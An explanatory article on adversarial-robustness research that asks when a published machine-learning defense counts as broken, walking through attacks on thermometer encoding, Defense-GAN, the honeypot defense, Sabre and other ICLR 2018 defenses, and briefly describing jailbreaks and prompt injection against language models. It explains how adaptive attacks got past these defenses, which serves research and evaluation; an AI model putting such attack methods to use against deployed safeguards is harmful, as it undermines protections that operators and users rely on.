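# When a published machine learning defense counts as broken

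## What a defense claims and what an attack must show

In machine learning, a defense is a method for keeping a model accurate or safe when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed defenses, first for image classifiers and later for language models, and other researchers have published attacks on them. Attacks quickly defeated most of the defenses for image classifiers, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A defeated defense is usually called "broken", but people use the word for several different findings.

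*Thermometer Encoding*, which Buckman, Roy and colleagues presented at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), proposed a defense that changes how an image classifier receives colour values. A classifier normally receives each value as a single number. Under this defense it receives a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the mercury in a thermometer, so 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. The paper combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked images generated during training, and reported that the model still classified about 80% of test images correctly under attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a stronger attack under the same limits, which reduced that accuracy to 30%.

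Readers can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the defense is broken. One reader says it is, because its accuracy under attack is 30%, fifty points below the claimed figure, and adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%. Another says it isn't, because an unprotected classifier drops to roughly zero under the same attack, and "broken" ought to mean that nothing useful is left. Some defenses leave little room for this disagreement. *fixing 1 line of code breaks Sabre* (Carlini, 2024) reduced the accuracy of a defense accepted at a leading security conference to 0%, though the defense was then changed in response.

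### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The inputs that do this damage are adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines one broadly, as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give two definitions in the slides for their talk on their paper. The first is any input crafted to fool a neural network, which they call correct but hard to formalize. The second is an input x′ that the model misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of some ordinary input x. They call this one easy to formalize but incomplete, and nearly every number in the image literature is based on it.

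The distance limit, ε, is the perturbation budget. Without it, an attacker could paste a photograph of a dog over a photograph of a cat, and the classifier would be correct to answer "dog". A small enough change is assumed not to alter the true label, so any change in the model's answer is an error.

How large a change is depends on how one measures it. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. A standard colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and researchers usually divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker move every number in the image by up to 8 steps in either direction, and none of them by 9. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may end up anywhere from 0 to 11, since it cannot go below zero.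 (Athalye and colleagues write 8/256, which is the same to three decimals.)

The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets permit different changes. Pictures in CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs on which Buckman and colleagues made their 80% claim, have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1, but its ℓ∞ distance is also 1, some thirty times the budget of 8/255. Of these two changes, an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 therefore allows only the second, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the first. Some papers, including that of Athalye and colleagues, also divide the ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels, so readers need to know which convention a paper uses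 to interpret its ℓ2 budget.

### What the percentages count

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker modifies each input within the stated limits. Strictly, an image should count as robust only if the model classifies every permitted version correctly. Trying every version is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted values for each of its 3,072 numbers, which gives as many as 10^3780 versions within the 8/255 limit. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find errors that this one missed.

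Reporting the results of several attacks separately can overstate a model's robustness. Suppose one attack fools the model on the first half of the test images and another fools it on the second half. Each alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 0%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging.

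Attack success rate is the share of targets on which the attacker reaches the stated goal. It can differ from 100% minus robust accuracy, depending on which images are counted. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly but only 30 under attack, the attack succeeded on 67% of the 90 images the model originally got right, while the model is wrong on 70% of all 100. Papers differ on which figure they report. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

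An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Thermometer encoding shows why this matters. Standard attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. They repeatedly compute which way to nudge each value to increase the model's error, then take a small step. Thermometer encoding leaves them no usable gradient, because the code stays the same until a colour value crosses a threshold, and then jumps. Buckman and colleagues' 80% holds up against the attack they wrote for this setting, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result. Athalye and colleagues' own attack sent each image through the real encoding but computed the direction of each step as if the code changed smoothly. These directions were slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. The attack exposed gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients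 useless to an attack without removing the inputs that fool the model.

With language models the attacker writes text, and two kinds of attack dominate. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the developer's restrictions on the model's outputs, often to obtain harmful instructions that the model would otherwise refuse to give. In a prompt injection, someone inserts untrusted text alongside the instructions of a more trusted party, such as the designer of an application. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Defenses for language models have followed the same pattern as earlier defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defenses, most of which had reported near-zero attack success, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

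### The five parts of a claim

A defense can be refuted only if its designers state the conditions under which they claim it holds. These conditions are its threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, they write, defense proposals are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Any defense fails if the attacker may do anything, including rewriting the model's weights. But a defense can't be refuted if its designers can add limits on the attacker after seeing the attack.

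Writing out a defense's claim in five parts makes it easier to decide whether an attack succeeds. In a sample claim from Athalye and colleagues, a defense achieves 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access, who can see the whole model and the defense. The table compares this claim with the one in the abstract of the thermometer paper.

| Part | What it settles | Model sentence of Athalye and colleagues | Abstract of Buckman and colleagues |
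|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which inputs count | Not stated | CIFAR-10 |
| Allowed changes | The distance measure and the budget | ℓ∞, 0.031 | Not stated (ℓ∞, 0.031 in the experiments) |
| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker can see | Full white-box access | White-box |
| Attacker's resources | Computing time, queries, attempts | Not stated | Only "the strongest known" attack |
| Figure | The robustness that remains | 90% | 79.16% |

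The attacker's goal belongs with the figure, since it decides what the percentage counts.

Under the strict rule, an attack refutes the claim if it keeps to the first four parts and lowers robustness below the figure in the fifth. One such attack is enough, because the figure is supposed to hold against every attack that the conditions permit. By this rule, the 80% for thermometer encoding is refuted, because the attack used the same data and budget with white-box access and reduced robustness to 30%.

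The rule also protects authors. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical defense claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, and an attacker who beats it with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 0.1 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, well above the claimed limit. They call such a result important and useful, but say it "is not a break of the defense", because nobody claimed robustness to such changes.

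### Where the rule runs out

Even the sentence that Athalye and colleagues offer as an example of a complete claim omits two of the five parts, the data and the attacker's resources. A version in their talk slides names the data, ImageNet, but still omits resources. The omission seems deliberate, because Athalye and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to cap an attacker's computing power artificially. In their view, a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. An author who had a modest attacker in mind may interpret the omission differently. Carlini and colleagues would also have everyone assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, whether or not the paper states this. Both conventions are sensible, but a critic whose attack relies on one of them has supplied part of the claim being refuted.

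The thermometer abstract has a subtler gap. It reports 79.16% accuracy "under the strongest known white-box attack". Taken literally, that is the result of an experiment, and the experiment replicates. The later attack refuted the natural reading, that the model is this robust against any attacker within the limits. Athalye and colleagues insist on that reading, and it is hard to see what use the figure would be without it, since no new attack could refute a claim of robustness only to the attack already tried.

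The rule also needs a margin for small drops in accuracy, but it doesn't specify one. Among the ICLR papers that Athalye and colleagues examined, one by Na and colleagues proposed a variant of adversarial training and claimed 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Under the rule as stated, this refutes the claim, but they say they were unable to reduce the claimed accuracy. That seems right, because they worked from their own reimplementations, and a rebuilt model could well differ from the original by a percentage point.

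In the same two cases, the weaker defense is the one whose claim survived. It keeps 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. The defense whose claim collapsed keeps 30% at 0.031, a harder test because the budget is twice as large. Someone who read only the verdicts would pick the weaker model, because the rule measures whether authors described their defense accurately, and a weak defense can pass if they claimed little for it.

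Readers usually want to know something else, which depends on why they care about robustness. Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons: stopping a real adversary, finding out how a system behaves in the worst case, and measuring how far machine learning still is from human ability. Someone who runs a spam filter, whose opponents never see the model's weights, may care little about white-box accuracy and a lot about clean accuracy. If attacks are rare and do little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary mail may be too much. For a worst-case analysis of a self-driving car's vision system, the claimed 80% would have been alarming even if true. A researcher tracking progress will compare the 30% with the 50% that adversarial training achieves alone and conclude that the encoding reduced robustness.

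The date of a break depends on all of these choices. Readers may choose different attacks as the break of the same defense, and so different dates, if one counts any fall below the stated figure, another waits until nothing useful is left, and a third fills in the missing limits differently.

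## Whether an attack refutes the evaluation, the code or the idea

An attack usually targets one trained model running the authors' released code. If it succeeds, it may count against the reported robustness figure, that model and code, the method as described in the paper, or the principle behind the method. The figure is usually refuted first and the principle last, but the principle behind a defense called Defense-GAN was refuted while its code still offered some protection.

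### The reported figure

One attack within the claimed conditions is enough to refute a figure, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found such attacks on thirteen defenses. They chose defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, and that clearly illustrated some concept. Where two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they kept one. They reported on every defense they initially selected, so they did not leave out any that held up. But because the sample was not random, their success against all thirteen cannot be used to estimate how many published defenses would fail.

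Nearly all thirteen teams had tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether those attempts were good enough. They say they did not aim to reduce accuracy to 0%, and they do not claim that the techniques "hold no merit whatsoever". They write that some versions may well improve robustness, but that anyone who claims this needs a strong adaptive evaluation to support it. They add in a footnote that most of the thirteen defenses were no more robust than a baseline model. Tramèr and colleagues offered every team the code or the attacked inputs. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply.

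One of the thirteen defenses, by Verma and Swami, combines many classifiers, each trained on a different yes-or-no division of the classes, and picks the class whose pattern of answers fits best. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Their code took logarithms in a numerically unstable way, which ruined the gradients that attacks follow. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps, accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels from five random starting points, and accuracy fell below 5%.

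An accuracy figure can also be shown to be wrong without running an attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), which broke Sabre, notes that the Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn every picture the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Sabre's developers replied that this is theoretically sound but does not guarantee that an attack method would find such changes. But turning a picture grey requires no search, and by replying this way they conceded that their figure measured accuracy against the attacks they ran.

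A poor evaluation doesn't by itself make the reported figure wrong. If a model happens to be robust, testing it with only weak attacks will give roughly the right number, even though those tests are poor evidence for it. Unless the number is impossible, as with Sabre, someone has to run a better attack to find out whether it is right.

### The trained model and its code

If an attacker runs the released model with the released code and gets wrong answers, there is little room to dispute that this model is broken. Confirmation from the defense's developers rules out a mistake in the attacker's copy. The method could still work, though, because the released code may contain a mistake that a better version would fix.

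One of the thirteen is a detector by Hu and colleagues that rejects an input if a little random noise changes the model's predictions, or if a standard attack would need unusually many steps to push the input into another class. The second test uses the number of steps as a stand-in for distance. The usual ℓ∞ attack keeps only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves the picture by a fixed amount. Hu and colleagues' code also kept the gradient's size, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the protected classifier to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without ever triggering the detector.

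Tramèr and colleagues also think the defense would probably have worked better with the usual steps. Hu and colleagues told them the sign was left out on purpose. If so, the code matches the method, and the failure isn't a coding mistake that the method might survive. The version with the usual steps is then a different, closely related defense, which Tramèr and colleagues leave to the reader as an exercise.

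### The method as described

An attack counts against a method only if the failure comes from something that every faithful version would share. K-Winners-Take-All, by Xiao and colleagues, is a clear case. It keeps the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which values are largest, so the output jumps, and the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the output a short distance away. Xiao and colleagues intended this effect. They claimed 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an ordinary network using the method, and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training.

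Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture at every step, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second. They attacked only the setting with the best reported results, so a differently tuned network might do better. But the method consists of the jumps, so a version without them would be a different method.

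Another way to test a method is to remove it and measure how much accuracy is lost. Mixup Inference, by Pang and colleagues, blends each input with other images and averages the model's predictions. It kept roughly 57% accuracy against Pang and colleagues' own adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack through the blending step itself, accuracy was 43.9%. The same model without blending keeps 42.5%, so almost all of the remaining robustness came from the underlying model.

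### The principle, and Defense-GAN

A principle can be implemented in many ways, and an attack on one implementation may even produce evidence for the principle. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels from a picture, reconstructs the picture from the rest, and trains the classifier on the reconstructions. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced a white-box result of about 35% accuracy, then lowered accuracy to 15% with a better attack. They also attacked the classifier alone, without the deletion and reconstruction, and could not get its accuracy below 10% at a perturbation budget that reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about zero. They took this as support for Yang and colleagues' intuition that training on reconstructed pictures produces somewhat more robust models.

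Yin and colleagues' defense, which trains a separate detector for each class on attacked images, had similar results. One version fell from 30% to 11% and the other from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues then suggested a change to the training that might make the defense stronger, so they probably did not consider the idea refuted.

Refuting a principle requires an argument that covers its best possible version. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found such an argument against *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018). Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a short list of random numbers (a latent code) into a picture that resembles the training data. Before classifying an input, the defense searches for the generated picture closest to the input and gives that picture to the classifier instead. The generator learned only from unmodified pictures, so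 this replacement should remove the attacker's changes.

Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. Suppose the generator can produce a picture that is very close to a real handwritten 7 but the classifier labels it a 2. A perfect search by the defense would return this picture unchanged, since the generator can produce it exactly, and the classifier would get it wrong. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Athalye and colleagues found such a picture every time. The pictures differed from the originals about one and a half times as much as they would need to for an attack on an unprotected classifier.

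This attack failed against the real Defense-GAN. The defense searches by gradient descent from several random starting points and rarely lands exactly on the closest picture. When given one of the adversarial pictures, it moved to a slightly different one that was often harmless. A second attack approximated the gradient, as the attack on thermometer encoding had, and succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list the 55% in their summary of results, with a note that the principle behind the defense has 0% accuracy.

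The Defense-GAN code kept 55% accuracy under attack because of errors in the search, which Samangouei and colleagues had not proposed as a defense. Someone who wants to use the code could fairly care more about that result than about the idea, but there was no reason to expect the protection to hold against an attacker who allowed for the errors.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, allowed for them in a revision of July 2019. Writing G(z) for the picture that the generator makes from a latent code z, they chose z to solve

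maximize over z: the average over random τ of L( C( G(z) + στ/‖τ‖ ), ℓ ), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051.

Here x is the original picture, ℓ its true label and C the classifier, and L measures how strongly C favors some wrong label. The term στ/‖τ‖ is a shift of fixed length σ in a random direction, and 784 is the number of pixels. The attack therefore seeks pictures that C still misclassifies after a small random shift, so errors in the search no longer make the attack fail. It reduced accuracy to 3% at the budget of the 2018 attack.

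Athalye and colleagues ran Defense-GAN with different settings from those in the original paper, so its defenders could have objected to the result. Jalal and colleagues also tried the original settings and got 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) credits the break to Jalal and colleagues and does not mention Athalye and colleagues' 2018 attack there.

The break of Defense-GAN refutes only the idea that projecting a picture onto a generator's output removes adversarial changes. Jalal and colleagues went on to use the same kind of generator to find difficult examples for adversarial training, and reported 96.26% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, where the best earlier result was 91.88%. An attack could still refute that claim, but the break of Defense-GAN is not evidence against it.

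### The honeypot defense and its amendment

In the cases so far, the defense did not change while people attacked it. Researchers often revise their defenses, though, and then readers have to ask which version the attack refuted.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) proposed planting weaknesses, called trapdoors, in a classifier during training. Attack algorithms look for the easiest way to change the model's answer, so they tend to find the trapdoors. Inputs that exploit a trapdoor produce a recognizable pattern of activity in the network, called the trapdoor's signature, and the defense rejects any input whose activity is too similar to it.

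Researchers often grade such a detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Carlini (2020) reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* that the defense's claimed AUC was at least 0.97 against existing attacks. He had offered to test the defense after CCS, a leading security conference, accepted the paper describing it.

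His first attack minimized a weighted sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for escaping the detector, and lowered the AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. His second attack pursued one goal at a time. While the classifier was still right, the attack moved toward a wrong answer in directions chosen not to trigger the detector. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack worked only on evading the detector. The AUC fell to 0.02, so the detector nearly always rated attacked pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. He kept to the original budget of 8/255, and the work took two and a half hours.

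Shan and colleagues amended the defense before publishing the final version of their paper. The amended detector compares only a small random selection of neurons, which the defender can keep changing, and a label may have several trapdoors. They described Carlini's attacks in the paper and conceded that these "effectively break" the base version. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the base version and about 40% when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. They called these results preliminary and said they had run short of time. Carlini did not test the amended version, which is why he called the break "partial" in his title.

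For a while, then, the version the reviewers had accepted was broken, and the evidence for the published version was a hurried test by its own authors. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) settled the question in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, using a more general form of Carlini's second attack. They describe the defense they attacked as including random selection of neurons. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean inputs, every attempt on CIFAR-10 produced the chosen wrong label and escaped detection. With it set to reject half of all clean inputs, which would make the classifier nearly useless, their text gives a success rate above 99.9%, but their table of results gives 92%. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the attacked images evaded their detector.

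### Sabre's four versions

Shan and colleagues changed their defense once and explained the change in print, while Sabre changed three times, in the code. Sabre tries to remove adversarial noise from an input before passing it to a classifier. Carlini attacked each release and needed to change only one line or one setting each time.

| Version of the code | What Sabre's authors had changed | What Carlini changed | Result |
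|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing yet | Used the true gradient, which the evaluation had replaced with a rough estimate | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Added rounding of pixel values | Replaced the faulty gradient of the rounding step with an estimate | Attack success of 21% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third (May 2024) | Some 300 lines, including a new rounding step | Skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
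| Fourth (June 2024) | Removed all rounding | Reversed the direction of each attack step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

In the first row, the attack refutes more than the reported figure. The authors had made a mistake in testing Sabre, though its noise removal ran as they had written it. Once the mistake was corrected, the defense had no robustness left, and the authors accepted this. But Carlini says that his attack has nothing to do with how Sabre works, and he doesn't explain its filtering. His attack therefore shows that this defense fails but gives almost no evidence about whether filtering could ever help.

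The second version of Sabre rounds MNIST pixels to 0 or 1. This gives some protection, because a change of at most 0.3 cannot push a nearly black or nearly white pixel past the midpoint. But other researchers had reported in 2017 that rounding alone limits the attack's success rate to 13%, and Sabre with rounding allowed 21%. When Carlini rounded to the nearest tenth instead, the attack succeeded every time, so all the robustness of the repaired defense came from rounding to 0 or 1.

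His CIFAR-10 result for that version was open to challenge because the authors had not provided a trained model and he had trained one himself with their code. They replied that CIFAR-10 needed a different adjustment. On 27 May they finished releasing new code and their own trained model, and he broke that model the same day.

The authors' account of the rounding also changed. At first they said it had always been part of Sabre, and that they had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. Carlini reports that they also called it a necessary component, missing from the first release by accident. Then they released the fourth version, without rounding, and said this was the code behind the original experiments. He doubts it, because that version has 100% accuracy under the standard attack, while the paper reported 93%. He sent them the pictures that had fooled the fourth version, and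 they would not check them.

### Is a repaired defense the same defense?

One can reasonably argue that the amended honeypot defense is the same defense, because it still plants trapdoors, lures attackers toward them and compares patterns of activity. Only the choice of neurons is new, and Shan and colleagues had already shown elsewhere in the paper that small random selections make workable signatures. Similarly, a program remains the same program after a security fix. If every fix made a new defense, authors could also escape any attack by changing a line, because the attack would have broken only the old defense.

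A repaired defense arguably shouldn't count as the same one, because authors measure robustness on a particular system and the measurement no longer describes that system once they change it. Showing that the repair stops the attack that prompted it doesn't help much. Tramèr and colleagues state in an informal theorem that for any attack, one can build a defense that stops it and still isn't robust. Athalye and colleagues therefore require that, after a change, the adaptive attack start again from knowledge of the new defense. Counting the repaired defense as the same one would also let it keep the standing that peer review gave the original. Carlini objects to this in Sabre's case, arguing that research code should match the experiments in the paper and should not change in major ways afterwards.

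The second case is stronger for deciding what an attack has refuted. A repaired defense is a new claim that needs a new figure and a new attempt to break it. The old break still counts against the old version, and it is a good reason to suspect the new one, particularly if the repair was added only to stop that attack. Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, seem to have counted this way, since they list the honeypot defense among four "previously unbroken" ones a year after Carlini published his break of the first version.

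## Partial and complete breaks

Carlini called his attack on the honeypot defense a partial break because he had not tested the amended version. More often, people call a break partial because the attack lowered the defense's accuracy below the reported figure without removing all of its protection. People have defined complete breaks in several ways, and some well-known defenses count as completely broken under only some of those definitions.

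### Four thresholds

Four quantities are enough to state the usual thresholds. Let R be the defended model's accuracy under the strongest known attack within the threat model, and B the robust accuracy of a baseline model under the same conditions. Let C be the robust accuracy claimed in the defense's paper, and N the defended model's clean accuracy.

| Threshold | Inequality | What it means if the defense meets it |
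|---|---|---|
| Claim | R < C | The reported figure was too high |
| Baseline | R ≤ B | The defense is no more robust than a model people already had |
| Half of clean | R < N/2 | The attack removes more than half of the model's correct answers |
| Near zero | R ≤ z, for a small z such as 10% | The attack removes almost all of them |

An attack that leaves 0% accuracy meets all four inequalities, provided the claimed accuracy was above 0%. An attack that leaves more than 0% may meet only some of them. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, C is 79% and R is 30%, so R is below the claim. R is also below the baseline if the baseline is adversarial training alone (about 50%), but not if it is an unprotected network (about 0%). R is below half of clean accuracy if the model classifies more than 60% of clean pictures correctly, but it is well above zero.

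The half-of-clean threshold comes from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break image defenses on their own. A defense falls below this threshold exactly when the attack succeeds on more than half of the pictures that the model originally got right. That success rate is (N − R)/N, which exceeds 50% exactly when R is below N/2.

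Only the claim threshold depends on what the paper claimed. A defense can count as broken under any of the other three thresholds on the day it is published, without a new attack, if its paper reports a low figure.

### The nine defenses of ICLR 2018

The thermometer result comes from a larger study by Athalye and colleagues, who examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist a white-box attacker. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST they attacked every picture in the test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen pictures and had to produce a particular wrong label for each. If a defense claimed robustness on MNIST and on a harder dataset, they tested only the harder one.

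| Defense | How it works | Data and budget | What its authors reported | Accuracy under the study's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes color values as rows of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 79% with adversarial training | 0% alone, 30% with adversarial training |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Flags inputs whose distances to their neighbors inside the network look unusual | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | No successes for an attack aimed at the detector | 5% |
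| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture before classifying it | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | Over 60% for the best versions | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Results against a one-step attack only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% of the pictures it originally got right | 0% |
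| PixelDefend | Moves the picture to a nearby one that a generative model rates as more probable | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the closest generated one | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 70% to over 95%, depending on the classifier | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked pictures | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | A figure that the study could not lower | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on pictures that fooled an earlier, already defended network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

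Athalye and colleagues say that they circumvented six of the nine defenses completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. In their talk slides, they describe the six as "broken (~0% accuracy)", so they must have counted the LID detector's 5% accuracy and PixelDefend's 9% as approximately zero.

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a program that answers "frog" for every picture is right 10% of the time, and no attacker can lower that. PixelDefend's accuracy under attack was slightly worse, at 9%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the same program would be right only about 0.1% of the time, so a model with 9% accuracy under attack would still do much better than a constant answer. A sensible value for z is therefore the accuracy of a constant answer, which is 1/k for k equally common classes.

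The LID detector's 5% is also worth less than it seems. In their appendix, Athalye and colleagues describe an attack that ignored the detector and simply made the classifier very confident in wrong answers. The classifier was right on 2% of the attacked pictures, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless. The 5% seems to be roughly the sum of the 2% it got right and the 3% it flagged. Since the detector also flags 2% of unmodified pictures, most of those 3% could be ordinary false alarms. (The appendix gives a budget of 0.015 for this attack, half the one in the summary of results.)

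A stronger objection to the word "complete" is that some of the 0% figures cover only part of what was proposed. For four of the six defenses, the study's summary lists the result for the defense alone, although the original paper proposed combining it with adversarial training. The best-known claim for thermometer encoding, one of the four, was about the combination, which kept 30% accuracy. PixelDefend, another of the four, was no more robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training by itself. In the slides, Athalye and colleagues answer "Not usually" to the question of whether they tried the defenses together with adversarial training. They also concede that they sometimes broke the parts of a defense only separately, and reply that several weak defenses usually don't add up to a strong one unless there is an argument that they cover each other's weaknesses. That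 is a reasonable expectation, but it leaves some of the proposed combinations untested.

The share of broken defenses depends on which papers one counts. An earlier version of the study covered eight defenses and reported circumventing seven. The final version adds cascade adversarial training, whose claim held, so the share fell from 88% to 78% (seven of nine) although no attack had become less effective. According to the slides, the conference had 13 defense papers, so the six complete breaks are 67% of the nine but 46% of the 13. One could also leave out the LID detector, because its authors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense. That leaves five complete breaks among eight defenses.

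The result for thermometer encoding with adversarial training also changed, from 20% in the earlier version to 30% in the final one. Either figure leads to the same verdict under every threshold above.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline threshold is clear only once someone has chosen the baseline. Buckman and colleagues compared thermometer encoding with adversarial training alone and claimed a gain of 29 points, but under the later attack thermometer encoding did about 20 points worse than that baseline.

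An unprotected network could still be the right comparison for some users. Adversarial training was hard to carry out on a dataset as large as ImageNet, as Athalye and colleagues note, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Someone who can't use it for these reasons would otherwise have no protection, and might be glad of 30% accuracy under attack. But this doesn't apply to thermometer encoding, because the version that kept 30% also needed adversarial training, which would have kept about 50% without the encoding.

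One way to separate partial from complete breaks is to calculate how much of the claimed gain survives:

G = (R − B) / (C − B)

If G is 1, the defense keeps its whole gain. If G is between 0 and 1, the break is partial. If G is 0 or less, the break is complete, because the defense is no better than the baseline. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, G is (30 − 50)/(79 − 50), or about −0.7, so the break is complete. For PixelDefend, compared with an unprotected network at roughly zero, G is 9/46, so it kept about a fifth of its claimed gain. It kept none when it was combined with adversarial training and compared with adversarial training alone. Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, kept about a tenth of its gain over the same model without blending. The formula counts this as a partial break, although few people would deploy a defense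 for a gain of 1.4 points.

A value of G below zero shows that a defense, as built and trained, does worse than the baseline, but not why it does. Athalye and colleagues think thermometer encoding hurt adversarial training because the model trained against Buckman and colleagues' attack, which was comparatively weak. The model learned to resist that attack but had no chance to adapt to the stronger one. If this is right, a model with the same encoding that trained against the stronger attack might do better than 30%, and the loss of 20 points may come from the training attack rather than the encoding.

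### What half of clean accuracy measures

The next table applies all four thresholds to the nine defenses. For thermometer encoding, it uses the combination with adversarial training, because the claim was about that combination. The baseline is adversarial training, and z is 10%.

| Defense | R | Below the claim | No better than adversarial training | Below half of clean | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
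| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LID detector | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input transformations | 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random resizing and padding | 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PixelDefend | 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defense-GAN | 55% | Yes | No comparison at this budget | No | No |
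| Adversarial training | 47% | No | It is the baseline | No | No |
| Cascade adversarial training | 15% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total | | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Three of the thresholds give seven broken defenses out of nine, but not the same seven. Defense-GAN is broken under the claim threshold but not under the half-of-clean threshold, and the reverse is true of cascade adversarial training.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) observed in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* that when attacks that take many small steps produce pictures that fool one adversarially trained network, those pictures tend to fool other networks trained by the same method. They therefore trained one network, collected the pictures that fooled it, and trained a second network on those pictures together with pictures from single-step attacks, which take less computation. They also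 penalized the second network for representing a clean picture and its attacked version differently. This second network was more robust to many-step attacks than earlier networks trained on single-step attacks, but less robust to single-step attacks.

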